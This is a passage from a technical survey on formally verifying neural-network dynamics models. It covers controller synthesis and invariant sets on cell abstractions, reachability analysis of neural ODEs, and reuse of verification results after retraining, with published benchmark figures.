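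Building the graph takes Nm enclosures for N cells and m inputs. If the input is added to the network's output, as in the example, N are enough, because changing the input only shifts the enclosure. The cells must cover the whole domain, but the inputs don't have to cover their whole range. Leaving out an input may prevent the controller from winning in some cases, but it can't make the result unsound.

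SCOTS, ROCS, pFaces and Dionysos were designed for systems with known equations, and it is unclear whether anyone has run them on a neural dynamics model. Adams and colleagues synthesised controllers for such models, and Mathiesen and colleagues did so for a neural cart-pole model with IntervalMDP.jl, but both used IMDPs. The clearest example for models without noise uses a custom program.

### Keeping a learned car model in its lane

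A control invariant set is a set of safe states from which the controller can always keep the next state in the set. A system that starts there can stay safe forever. To find one on a graph, we reverse the backward algorithm by starting with all safe cells and repeatedly removing those for which no input keeps every successor in the remaining set.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, do this for ReLU dynamics models without storing a graph. They represent the current set as a union of boxes and test each box as follows:

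1. Use interval propagation to enclose the next states under all allowed inputs. If the enclosure misses the current set, the box fails.
2. Otherwise, search for one input that sends the whole box back into the current set.
3. If there is no such input, cut the box in two and test both parts. Drop a box that still fails at the smallest allowed width.

The boxes that pass form the next set, and the procedure stops when the set no longer changes. If the result is not empty, it is a control invariant set.

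Step 2 searches the continuous range of inputs instead of a fixed list. A mixed-integer program treats the input u as an unknown and propagates intervals whose endpoints depend on u through the network. Each neuron needs three binary variables, one each for an interval that lies below zero, contains zero or lies above zero. Interval propagation gives loose bounds, so the program can miss an input that would work. Splitting the boxes into smaller ones partly compensates for this.

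The test system was a car that travels at 6 m/s and must stay in a lane 3.5 m wide. Its dynamics model had hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons and was trained on a million transitions generated from standard equations for a car. The two state variables were the sideways position of the rear axle and, approximately, the sideways position of the front axle. With steering limited to 5° and a grid of 32 × 32 cells, the procedure stopped after 27 rounds, of a theoretical maximum of 1,025. It called the solver 5,478 times and took an average of 0.0765 seconds per call, or about seven minutes in total.

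A 64 × 64 grid took 48 rounds and gave a larger invariant set, because smaller boxes are easier to steer back as a whole. With steering of up to 20°, the entire safe box was invariant and one round was enough. The method's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the results for two variables are weak evidence of how it would perform on larger systems.

The procedure also stores an input for every box, which gives a controller that applies the same input throughout each box. Li and colleagues then use the invariant set in a more flexible controller, which plans five steps ahead, applies the first input and plans again. It only has to keep the next state in the set. Every state in the set has an input that does this, so the controller always has a safe choice. The controller took 0.0074 seconds per step on average, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

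The guarantee covers only the network. Li and colleagues report a squared prediction error below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ on samples, which corresponds to about 1.1 cm per step. Full steering at 5° moves the front of the car by about 5 cm per step, so errors of this size could matter near the edge of the set. Li and colleagues leave accounting for this error to future work.

### Other uses of neural networks in synthesis

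Neural networks also help with synthesis when the system itself isn't a neural dynamics model.

Sun and Shoukry (2021) developed *NNSynth*, which uses a neural network to guide the search for a controller. Their systems are noisy and have known equations, and a Gaussian process models the error in those equations. They first train the network as a controller on expert data, then evaluate it at the centre of each cell to get a proposed input. The abstraction contains only that input and a few close to it. For example, if two inputs have 20 levels each, keeping nine of the 400 combinations for each cell makes the abstraction about 44 times smaller.

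If the best controller on this small abstraction isn't good enough, a network learns to imitate it, trains further on the expert data and proposes new inputs. Sun and Shoukry report speedups of more than 50 or even 100 times on high-dimensional systems. The network has no guarantee of its own, so a poor proposal can waste time but can't make an unsafe controller pass. But the abstraction computes transition probabilities only from the centres of cells, so the guarantee also depends on choosing the cell size and safety margin correctly.

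A network can also compress an existing abstraction. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) trains one network to predict the box of successors for each cell and input, and another to predict the predecessors. The method computes the prediction error for every entry in the abstraction and enlarges the networks' outputs to cover it. This makes the compressed version sound without a neural network verifier, because there are finitely many entries to check. The same check isn't possible for a neural dynamics model, because it has infinitely many states.

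The game algorithm runs on the two corrected networks. The backward network lists cells that might win, and the forward network confirms which of them do. A third network stores the finished controller, together with a table of the cells where its output would be wrong. On average, this reduced the memory needed for synthesis by a factor of 131,000 and the memory for the controller by a factor of 7,130. But the full abstraction still has to be built first and stored on disk, so the method doesn't reduce the number of enclosures that must be computed. Enlarging the outputs also adds extra edges, which can turn winning cells into losing ones.

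*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) trains a controller against a finite abstraction of a system with known equations. A ReLU controller applies an affine law u = Kx + b on each of its linear regions. The method divides the possible values of K and b into finitely many sets and labels the abstraction's edges with these sets. Each label therefore stands for many controllers whose input u can vary with the state x within a cell.

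The algorithm works backward from the obstacles, marking a cell as unsafe if every label may lead to an unsafe cell. Each remaining cell has at least one safe label. Training is standard, except that a linear program adjusts the output layer's weights so that K and b stay within the chosen safe set on every linear region that meets the cell. This guarantees that the trained controller avoids the obstacles, but not that it reaches the goal, so a verifier has to check that after training, and parts of the controller may need retraining.

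## How is a continuous-time neural ODE abstracted?

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a network g that outputs the state's rate of change, dx/dt = g(x), instead of the next state. Solving this equation from the current state predicts the state a time τ later. The flow maps each state to the state τ later, and it replaces f. Since τ can have any length, these models suit data recorded at irregular intervals.

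With ReLU, tanh and most other activations, exactly one trajectory passes through each state. Trajectories therefore never merge, and solving the ODE backward in time recovers a state's earlier values. The tent network maps both 1/4 and 3/4 to 1/2, so it can't be the flow of a neural ODE with one state variable.

The example for this section has two state variables:

x₁′ = 1 − ReLU(x₁), x₂′ = −x₂,

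where the prime marks a rate of change. (A ReLU network can output −x₂ as ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂).) In the cell Q = [0, 1] × [1, 2], x₁ rises towards 1 and x₂ shrinks by the factor e^(−t).

### Why the solver's steps are not enough

Euler's method, the simplest numerical solver for differential equations, replaces x by x + h·g(x) at each step of length h. This step is a residual network, one that adds its output to its input, so all the earlier methods for finding edges apply to it. However, the resulting graph is sound for the solver but not for the exact flow of the differential equation.

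With h = 0.5, Euler's method halves x₂. If the cells are half-open, every state in Q then moves to the cell below, so the graph has no self-loop at Q. But the exact flow multiplies x₂ by only 0.61 in that time, so states in Q that start with x₂ above 1.65 are still there after the step, and the graph should include the self-loop.

Even a perfectly accurate solver would leave the times between samples unchecked. After one time unit, the flow takes Q to values of x₂ between 0.37 and 0.74. An obstacle at 0.8 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.9 lies outside this range, yet every trajectory from Q has passed through it.

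A neural ODE can depend on the solver used to train it. *ResNet After All* shows that a model trained with overly coarse steps can lose much of its accuracy when run with a more precise solver. If a model will only ever run with one solver, a graph of that solver's steps is the right one to check. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* introduces GAINS, which restricts the solver to discrete step sizes, represents its possible trajectories as a graph and propagates bounds through it. This graph describes the solver's steps rather than cells of the state space.

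### Sampling time

The first construction fixes a period τ and computes two sets for each cell. An enclosure of the states reached after τ determines the edges. A tube containing all the states in between determines whether an edge is unsafe, as the intermediate enclosures do for edges that span several steps.

Most methods begin with a rough tube. One guesses a box B, bounds g on it by interval propagation, and checks that these bounds keep every state from the cell inside B for time τ. For Q and τ = 0.5, one possible guess is 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. The rate of change of x₂ is then between −2 and 0, so x₂ falls by at most 1 and stays above 0, which confirms the guess. If the check fails, one enlarges B or shortens τ.

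**Taylor models.** Taylor's theorem gives the exact error of an Euler step:

x(τ) = x + τ·g(x) + (τ²/2)·g′(x*)g(x*),

where g′ is the matrix of derivatives of g and x* is an unknown state on the trajectory, possibly a different one for each coordinate. Since x* lies in the tube, bounding the last term over the tube bounds the error. For x₂ in the example, the last term is x₂*/8, which lies between 0 and 0.25. After half a time unit, x₂ therefore lies in 0.5x₂ + [0, 0.25], or between 0.5 and 1.25 for the whole cell. The exact range is 0.61 to 1.21, and the self-loop is back.

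A Taylor model keeps the polynomial and the error interval separate, so the next period can start from the polynomial instead of a box. This limits the wrapping effect. Adding the second-order term changes the result to 0.625x₂ + [−0.042, 0], with an error interval one sixth as wide. Higher orders need derivatives that don't exist where a ReLU switches.

*Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) uses the same error term to transfer safety proofs between a neural ODE and the residual network x + g(x). The method encloses the outputs of one model, adds the error set and checks whether the result lies within the safe region. On a five-dimensional tanh model that settles to a fixed point, the error was at most 0.064 in any coordinate, while an earlier formula based on a Lipschitz constant gave a bound of 0.64. Some simulated outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the enclosure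 of the residual network, so the proof needed the error set.

The published result covers smooth activations and one time unit, but replacing g by τ·g extends it to any period τ. Analyzing the residual network in place of the neural ODE saves less work than it seems to, because bounding the error between them already requires a reachable tube for the neural ODE, and that tube contains the final states. The result is more useful for proving properties of the residual network with a neural ODE tool.

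**Zonotopes.** CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, can replace g by a linear approximation around the current set. It solves the linear equation and adds a bound on the approximation error. The linear solution maps zonotopes to zonotopes, so a pure rotation causes no wrapping. The example is affine in Q, so it has no approximation error there.

**Mixed monotonicity.** Interval methods follow only the lower and upper ends of a box. The lower end of a coordinate has to move at least as far down as the slowest or most negative rate on that face of the box requires, and the upper end is treated in the same way. To compute these rates, one uses a decomposition function F(a, b), which equals g(a) when a = b, never falls when the other coordinates of a rise, and never rises when b rises. The ends then follow

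lower′ = F(lower, upper), upper′ = F(upper, lower).

This embedding system has twice as many variables as the original, but a single solution gives a box for every moment. For systems with a neural controller, Jafarpour and colleagues construct one from CROWN's bounds. The embedding system is itself a differential equation, so its numerical solution also needs an error bound.

The boxes in the example are exact because neither coordinate's rate depends on the other coordinate. Under the rotation x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁, the width of a square box grows by a factor of eᵗ, so after one full turn (t = 2π) the box is 535 times too wide.

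*Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) applies the method using only bounds on the derivatives of g. Its comparison covers a two-dimensional spiral over one time unit and the fixed-point model over two time units. The sizes below are apparently areas relative to the area covered by simulated states, with the fixed-point model projected onto its first two coordinates.

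| Method | Spiral: size | Spiral: time (s) | Fixed point: size | Fixed point: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, whole initial set | 1.61 | 19.64 | 1.33 | 13.22 |
| CORA, boundary only | 1.15 | 70.83 | 1.18 | 109.1 |
| NNV 2.0 | 1.71 | 17.25 | 2.52 | 11.98 |
| Mixed monotonicity, one run | 24.59 | 0.66 | 2.29 | 0.83 |
| Mixed monotonicity, in increments | 24.59 | 63.13 | 2.29 | 25.41 |

The method was 30 times as fast as CORA on the spiral and 16 times as fast on the fixed-point model. A headline figure of 131 times compares it with CORA's slower boundary run. Its boxes were very loose on the spiral, but on the fixed-point model they were tighter than NNV's sets in all three projections listed. Working in increments didn't help, because restarting the embedding system from its current box continues the same solution.

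### Tools that start from one initial set

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) extended NNV to models that combine neural ODEs with ordinary layers. NNV uses CORA's zonotopes for nonlinear neural ODEs, and star sets for linear neural ODEs and ordinary layers. The table gives run times for three nonlinear models.

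| Model | State variables | Horizon | GoTube (s) | JuliaReach (s) | NNV (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 2 | 10 | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Fixed point | 5 | 10 | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 2 | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

Flow\*, a tool based on Taylor models, exceeded the two-hour limit on every nonlinear model. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per tool, so an expert might get better results from each.

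In another test, learned neural ODEs replaced the vehicle dynamics in an adaptive cruise control benchmark, while the neural controller stayed the same. NNV proved that the car keeps a safe distance in every version. The analysis took 14.9 seconds with the original dynamics, 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds with a nonlinear one.

GoTube differs from the other two tools because its guarantee is statistical. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) developed the theory behind it. The method starts from a ball of initial states and uses random search to estimate how far the states can be from the centre's trajectory at each time. The resulting tube therefore contains all the states only with a chosen probability.

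A graph built from such tubes would not be sound. To be 99% confident about 10,000 cells at once, one could allow each cell a failure probability of one in a million. The theoretical bound on the number of search steps grows logarithmically as this probability shrinks, so each cell would need only about three times as many steps as it would for 99% confidence in that cell alone. But the bound also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

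Set-boundary analysis suits neural ODEs because their flows are always invertible. Liang and colleagues proved a spiral model safe over six time units by dividing the boundary of the initial set into 16 pieces, which took 221 seconds. Using the whole set required 49 pieces and 671 seconds. A program that computed edges this way would also have to include every cell enclosed by the boundary's image, since states from the interior land there.

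All of these methods compute reachable sets from one initial set, and none builds a graph of the whole state space. The same is true of *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), a newer toolbox, although it can divide the initial set when a first analysis is too imprecise. One could build a time-sampled graph by running such a tool once per cell. NNV took 1.3 seconds to analyze the fixed-point model over half a time unit. At that speed, ten cells per coordinate would require 100,000 runs and about 36 hours, and initial sets larger than the one tested could take longer.

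### Crossing faces

The second construction leaves out time and records only which neighbouring cell a trajectory can enter next. It adds an edge from a cell to its neighbour if g can point into the neighbour somewhere on their shared face, so no differential equation has to be solved.

One state variable is constant on a face, so the query covers a set with one dimension less than the cell. It also concerns only one output of g, the rate perpendicular to the face. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper bound on this rate, which settle both directions at once. These are the outward rates for Q:

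| Face | Outward rate | Can a trajectory leave here? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, x₁ = 0 | −1 | no |
| Right, x₁ = 1 | 0 | no |
| Lower, x₂ = 1 | 1 | yes |
| Upper, x₂ = 2 | −2 | no |

The only edge from Q therefore leads to the cell below. On the right face the outward rate is exactly zero, so a state there moves down along the face without crossing it. Outward rounding would turn this zero into a small positive number and add a spurious edge. Moving the boundary to x₁ = 1.01 makes the outward rate −0.01, so rounding no longer adds the edge.

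The graph is sound because a trajectory can't cross a face on which the outward rate is never positive. This relies on g having no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, which holds for the usual activations. If the cells include their boundaries, a trajectory that passes exactly through a corner is in all the adjoining cells for an instant, so the path in the graph can go through them one face at a time. With exact bounds, every edge also corresponds to a real crossing, because a positive rate at any point of the face carries nearby states across.

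On a uniform grid in n dimensions, a cell has at most 2n successors. In ten dimensions that is at most 20, whereas a cell in a time-sampled graph has 1,024 on average if the flow neither stretches nor shrinks the cells.

A graph with fewer edges doesn't always have fewer spurious paths. Suppose every state moves right at speed 1 and up at speed 0.01, and the cells are unit squares. A real trajectory rises one row for every 100 columns. The face-crossing graph has an edge to the right and an edge upward from each cell, so it contains a path that goes straight up forever. In a time-sampled graph with period 1, every step moves one column to the right and may also rise one row, so paths can still be far too steep, but none can be vertical.

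Face crossings also don't show whether a trajectory ever leaves a cell. A graph built only from these crossings has no self-loops, so a model checker would treat every trajectory as eventually leaving its cell, even if some never do. Each cell therefore needs a self-loop unless a separate proof shows that all trajectories leave it. This is easy to prove for Q, where x₂ is at least 1 and so falls at a speed of at least 1. Since the cell is 1 high, every trajectory leaves within one time unit, and it must leave through the lower face. The proof needs one more bound-propagation query, this time on the whole cell.

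The cell below, [0, 1] × [0, 1], has no edges to other cells. It correctly keeps its self-loop because trajectories approach the resting point (1, 0) and stay in the cell forever.

### What each graph proves about timing

In a time-sampled graph, every edge takes exactly τ, so the graph can be used to prove where the state is at a given time. With τ = 1, the only successor of Q is the cell below, so every trajectory from Q is in that cell after one time unit. With τ = 0.5, Q also has a self-loop. Peper and colleagues use a test for self-loops, which shows here that no trajectory is still in Q after two periods, again one time unit.

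The graph gives the period in which a crossing happens, but not the exact moment or the order of events within that period. If the tube touches both a goal and an obstacle during one period, the state may have reached the goal first, but the graph isn't enough to prove it. A shorter period makes the timing more precise but requires more steps, and each step adds error.

A face-crossing graph preserves the order in which a trajectory visits cells, because it records every cell the trajectory enters. It doesn't record time, so only properties without ○ carry over to the neural ODE.

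A proof that trajectories leave a cell can also give a time limit for leaving it, and the limits for the cells on a path add up to a limit for the whole path. The proof above gives a limit of 1 time unit for Q, while the true limit is ln 2, or about 0.69. Cutting Q at x₂ = 1.5 gives a tighter limit. In the upper half x₂ falls at a speed of at least 1.5, so trajectories leave that half within 0.33 time units, and they leave the lower half within 0.5. The total is 0.83, and thinner slices bring it closer to 0.69.

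Minimum times are harder to prove, because a trajectory can cut across the corner of a cell in almost no time. A face-crossing graph therefore usually can't rule out an event happening too early. It is also a poor fit for a digital controller, which changes its input at fixed times rather than when the state enters a new cell.

The hybrid automaton in *Neural Abstractions* comes closest to a graph of this second kind. It represents a ReLU neural ODE that approximates a nonlinear system with a certified error bound. The reachability tool SpaceEx analyses the automaton, treating the error as a disturbance. Unlike a finite face-crossing graph, the automaton retains timing. It is unclear whether anyone has built a finite face-crossing graph for a trained neural ODE, even though the queries needed are simpler than those existing verifiers already answer.

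## What can be kept after the network is retrained?

Engineers usually retrain a dynamics model when new data arrive, and each update changes the weights that the old proof depends on. The old graph may lack a transition that the new network makes. Rebuilding the graph from scratch always works, but it repeats every verifier call, including those whose results would not change.

### Slack in the old enclosures

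Suppose the outputs of the old and new networks differ by at most ε in each coordinate on some cell. Widening the old box by ε on every side, as with the margin for model error, makes it enclose the new network's image of the cell. If the widened box reaches no cells that the old box didn't, the old list of successors is still sound.

In n dimensions the box has 2n faces. If a face falls at random on a grid with cells of width η, the probability that it crosses a cell boundary when it moves outward by ε is ε/η. If we treat the faces as independent, the share of cells whose successors can change is

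1 − (1 − ε/η)^(2n).

For n = 3, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. The other 94% of cells can keep their successors, although some of the old edges may now be spurious. Finer grids and more dimensions leave less slack, as these shares for ε = 0.001 show:

| State variables | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 34% |
| 3 | 6% | 47% |
| 6 | 11% | 72% |

Ten updates that each move the output by 0.001 can together move it by 0.01, which raises the share for three variables and η = 0.1 from 6% to 47%. Comparing each new network with the one that produced the stored enclosures is better than adding up the changes, because successive updates may partly cancel.

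The tent network has no slack because its images end exactly on cell boundaries. Changing the cells slightly to [−0.03, 0.34), [0.34, 0.66) and [0.66, 1.01] creates some. The images are then [0, 0.68), [0.68, 1] and [−0.02, 0.68]. With these cells, the graph stays sound for any new network within 0.01 of the old one, but it needs a seventh edge, from the first cell to the third.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves a similar rule for classifiers. A robustness proof for a pruned network (one with some weights removed) carries over to the original if the winning class leads by more than 2ε. The lead must exceed 2ε because both class scores can each change by up to ε. An edge depends on one output and a fixed cell boundary, so a slack of ε is enough.

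### Bounding the difference directly

To use the slack, we need a value for ε. The obvious way to get one is to bound both networks separately and subtract, but this gives very loose results. Suppose retraining moves the point where the tent network's second neuron switches from 0.5 to 0.49, so the new network is

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.49).

On cell B, the exact image is [2/3, 1] for f and about [0.627, 0.98] for g. Subtracting these intervals bounds g(x) − f(x) between −0.373 and 0.313, while the true range is −0.04 to 0. The bound is loose because the subtraction allows f and g to be evaluated at different states, so even two copies of f would appear to differ by up to 1/3 on B. Tighter enclosures can't help, since both images are already exact.

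*ReluDiff* (2020), by Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang, introduced differential verification, which follows the difference itself through the layers. If y is the old network's output at some layer and Δ is the difference between the new output and the old one, the difference after the next affine layer is

W′Δ + (W′ − W)y + (b′ − b),

where W′ and b′ are the new weights and biases. Only the earlier difference and the changes in the weights and biases contribute. A ReLU can't enlarge the difference, because if its inputs differ by Δ, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ.

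In the example, the inputs to the second neuron differ by 0.01, so its outputs differ by 0 to 0.01. Multiplying by the output weight of −4 gives a range of −0.04 to 0, which is exact. On cell A, the neuron is off in both networks, so the difference is zero and the old enclosure needs no widening.

An ordinary verifier can also bound g(x) − f(x) if it is given a combined network that outputs this difference, but the bounds are loose, even for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because the verifier relaxes the two copies of each neuron separately.

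Later tools mainly improve the treatment of unstable neurons. *NeuroDiff* (2020) adds tighter convex approximations. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) computes a zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, all sharing the same unknowns. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) includes an example with two identical networks, where the differential zonotope gives exactly [0, 0] and separate zonotopes don't.

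Differential analysis must track both networks and their difference, so it takes more computation than one new enclosure by bound propagation. Recomputing every cell is therefore simpler for a graph built from one CROWN enclosure per cell. Slack is more useful if the old edges came from slow queries to a complete verifier, or if one difference bound can cover a large block of cells.

The layer-by-layer comparison also assumes that each neuron has a counterpart in the new network. This is reasonable if training continued from the old weights. A network trained from a new random start may compute nearly the same function with its neurons in a different order, and the difference bounds would then be very loose.

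### Reusing branching decisions

When a complete verifier uses branch and bound, it leaves behind a tree of splits, most of which fix a neuron as on or off. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, present a tool called IVAN that reuses this tree:

1. Score each split by how much it tightened the bounds on the old network.
2. Remove the splits that achieved little.
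3. Compute bounds for the new network at the leaves of the remaining tree. If they prove the property at every leaf, it holds, because the leaves together cover the whole input region.
4. Split any undecided leaf further, with a preference for neurons that scored well before.

A bad tree can waste time but can't cause a wrong answer, since the bounds at every leaf come from the new weights. In the paper's small example, a proof takes nine bound computations from scratch, five with the old tree and three with the pruned tree.

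The main tests used classifiers of small images whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on average, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Most of the gain came from hard queries. On one classifier, a single query took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5, while 83 easy queries sped up little or not at all. This is a drawback for abstractions, where most queries are easy, because a query that CROWN settles without splitting leaves no tree to reuse.

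Reusing the old tree can slow verification when the update is larger. Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight in five classifiers. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting from scratch. With 5%, it was slower than starting from scratch on one network, and with 10% it was slower on four of the five.

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar pattern for its tool DeepInc, which first checks the branch where the old search found a counterexample. The new counterexample was in that branch in over 90% of the cases where DeepInc found one faster than the ordinary verifier, and in none of the cases where DeepInc was slower.

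If only the last layer changes, we can calculate in advance whether the old tree will still work. Suppose the old proof shows that an output coordinate stays at least m away from the forbidden value, and that the last hidden layer's output has length at most r. Ugare and colleagues prove that the same tree works if the change in the weight matrix has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most m/r. With m = 0.01 and r = 2, the limit is 0.005. The handwriting models of Yang and colleagues fit this case because training adjusts only their output layer.

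### Reusing regions inside the network

Another approach keeps sets from the middle of the old proof, which Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) call templates in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*. A template is a region at a hidden layer from which the remaining layers can only produce outputs that satisfy the property. Their tool, FANC, builds templates on the old network and adjusts them until they are valid for the new one. The verifier then only has to propagate an input set as far as the template's layer. If the result lies inside the template, the proof is complete.

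On image classifiers, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as the zonotope verifier DeepZ. The median speedup was 1.55 times for networks with rounded weights and 1.48 times for pruned networks. In an abstraction, one template for the property "the next state stays in the domain" could serve many cells. Templates require a property to prove, so they don't help compute the enclosures themselves.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the benefit of templates varies widely. Their tool FastCert chooses where to place templates and uses none if they are unlikely to save time. On average, it was 1.3 times as fast as an existing template method, but only 1.13 times as fast in the settings where templates work well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from not using templates when they are unlikely to help.

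*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), by Chih-Hong Cheng and Rongjie Yan, stores a set for each layer and checks whether the new layers still map each set into the next. This replaces one deep query with several shallow ones. The stored sets can also help when the domain grows. If the first few layers map the added states into one of these sets, the rest of the old proof covers them.

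Some information can't be carried over safely. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) records combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has shown to be impossible. New weights may make such a combination possible, so reusing the record after retraining could remove a genuine edge. The records remain valid when one splits a cell without changing the network. On safety certificates for a spacecraft with four state variables, this reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

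The evaluations of IVAN, FANC and FastCert used image classifiers, apart from IVAN's runs on the ACAS Xu networks, which choose manoeuvres and don't predict a next state. How much these methods would save on a retrained dynamics model is therefore an open question.

### Recomputing only the affected cells

Symbolic control offers more direct evidence about updating a graph. In *Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment*, Bai, Mallik and colleagues (2019) consider systems with known equations and a bound on disturbances and model errors. When the bound changes in one region, their algorithm recomputes the transitions from that region and its neighbours. If a trajectory from a recomputed cell can pass through the region between two samples, the algorithm also queues that cell's neighbours for recomputation.

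| System | State variables | Cell–input pairs in changed region | Pairs recomputed | Full computation (s) | Local update (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 12.5% | 18.75% | 815 | 235 |
| Vehicle | 5 | 9% | 14.4% | 34 | 8 |

A neural dynamics model with discrete steps has no states between samples, so the queue is unnecessary. If new data change only the error margin in some region, one has to update only the cells that overlap that region. The effects of retraining are harder to confine to one region, because changing one weight can affect the output over much of the domain. Bounds on the difference between the old and new networks' outputs can show which cells are affected, but in the worst case retraining affects every cell.

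*Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) updates the abstraction of a learned model, recomputing a cell's transitions only if new data have reduced the model's variance there by enough. The old transitions can stay because they come from error bounds on the physical system, which remain true when better bounds are found. If a graph is sound only with respect to a network, its old transitions may not be sound after retraining, because the new network may do something the old one never did.

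If the cells are activation regions, retraining moves their boundaries and changes the affine map in each one. The old polytopes can still serve as ordinary cells, but their images may no longer be exact. In the example, the switch at 0.49 now lies inside the old region [0, 1/2].

IVAN's trees of neuron splits can't be reused with a new architecture, because the neurons they refer to no longer exist. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification in general as requiring the same architecture and similar parameters. Splits of the input box refer only to state variables, so they could still be a starting point. Slack also works across architectures if some other method can bound the difference between the old and new networks.

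If the domain grows and the network stays the same, the program can reuse the enclosures it stored for the old cells and compute new ones for the added cells. For each old cell with an edge to "outside", it adds edges to any new cells that the stored enclosure meets, and removes the edge to "outside" unless the enclosure extends beyond the new domain.

### Updating the verdict

Even if an update changes only a few edges, it can change the verdict for cells far away. The retrained tent network g has these successors on the original three cells:

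| Cell | Successors before | Successors after |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | A, B |
| B | C | B, C |
| C | A, B, C | A, B, outside |

A has the same successors as before, but the graph now contains the path A, B, C, outside, so it no longer proves that trajectories from A stay in the domain. This path is spurious because only trajectories that start above 0.98 leave the domain: the largest value of g is 0.98, and g maps [0, 0.98] into itself. Cutting C just above 0.98 and extending the domain slightly below 0 restores the proof for A and B.

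The model checker therefore has to run again after every change to the graph, but it can sometimes start from the old result. If the update only adds edges, the set of cells that are certain to stay safe can only shrink, so the algorithm can start from the old safe set and remove cells. If the update only removes edges, the set of cells that are certain to reach the goal can only grow, so the algorithm can start from the old winning set and add cells. Neither method works when an update both adds and removes edges, as here.

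*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) uses the old solution as a warm start for systems with unknown dynamics and additive noise. This is valid because the abstraction can only become more precise as data arrive. The method works best when new data change the graph locally.

For ordinary graphs, a full rerun often takes little time. Bai and colleagues recomputed their controllers from scratch, which took 17 seconds for the quadrotor and 2 seconds for the vehicle. A warm start could help more for interval Markov decision processes. For the neural cart-pole model of Mathiesen and colleagues, solving the abstraction took more than twice as long as building it.
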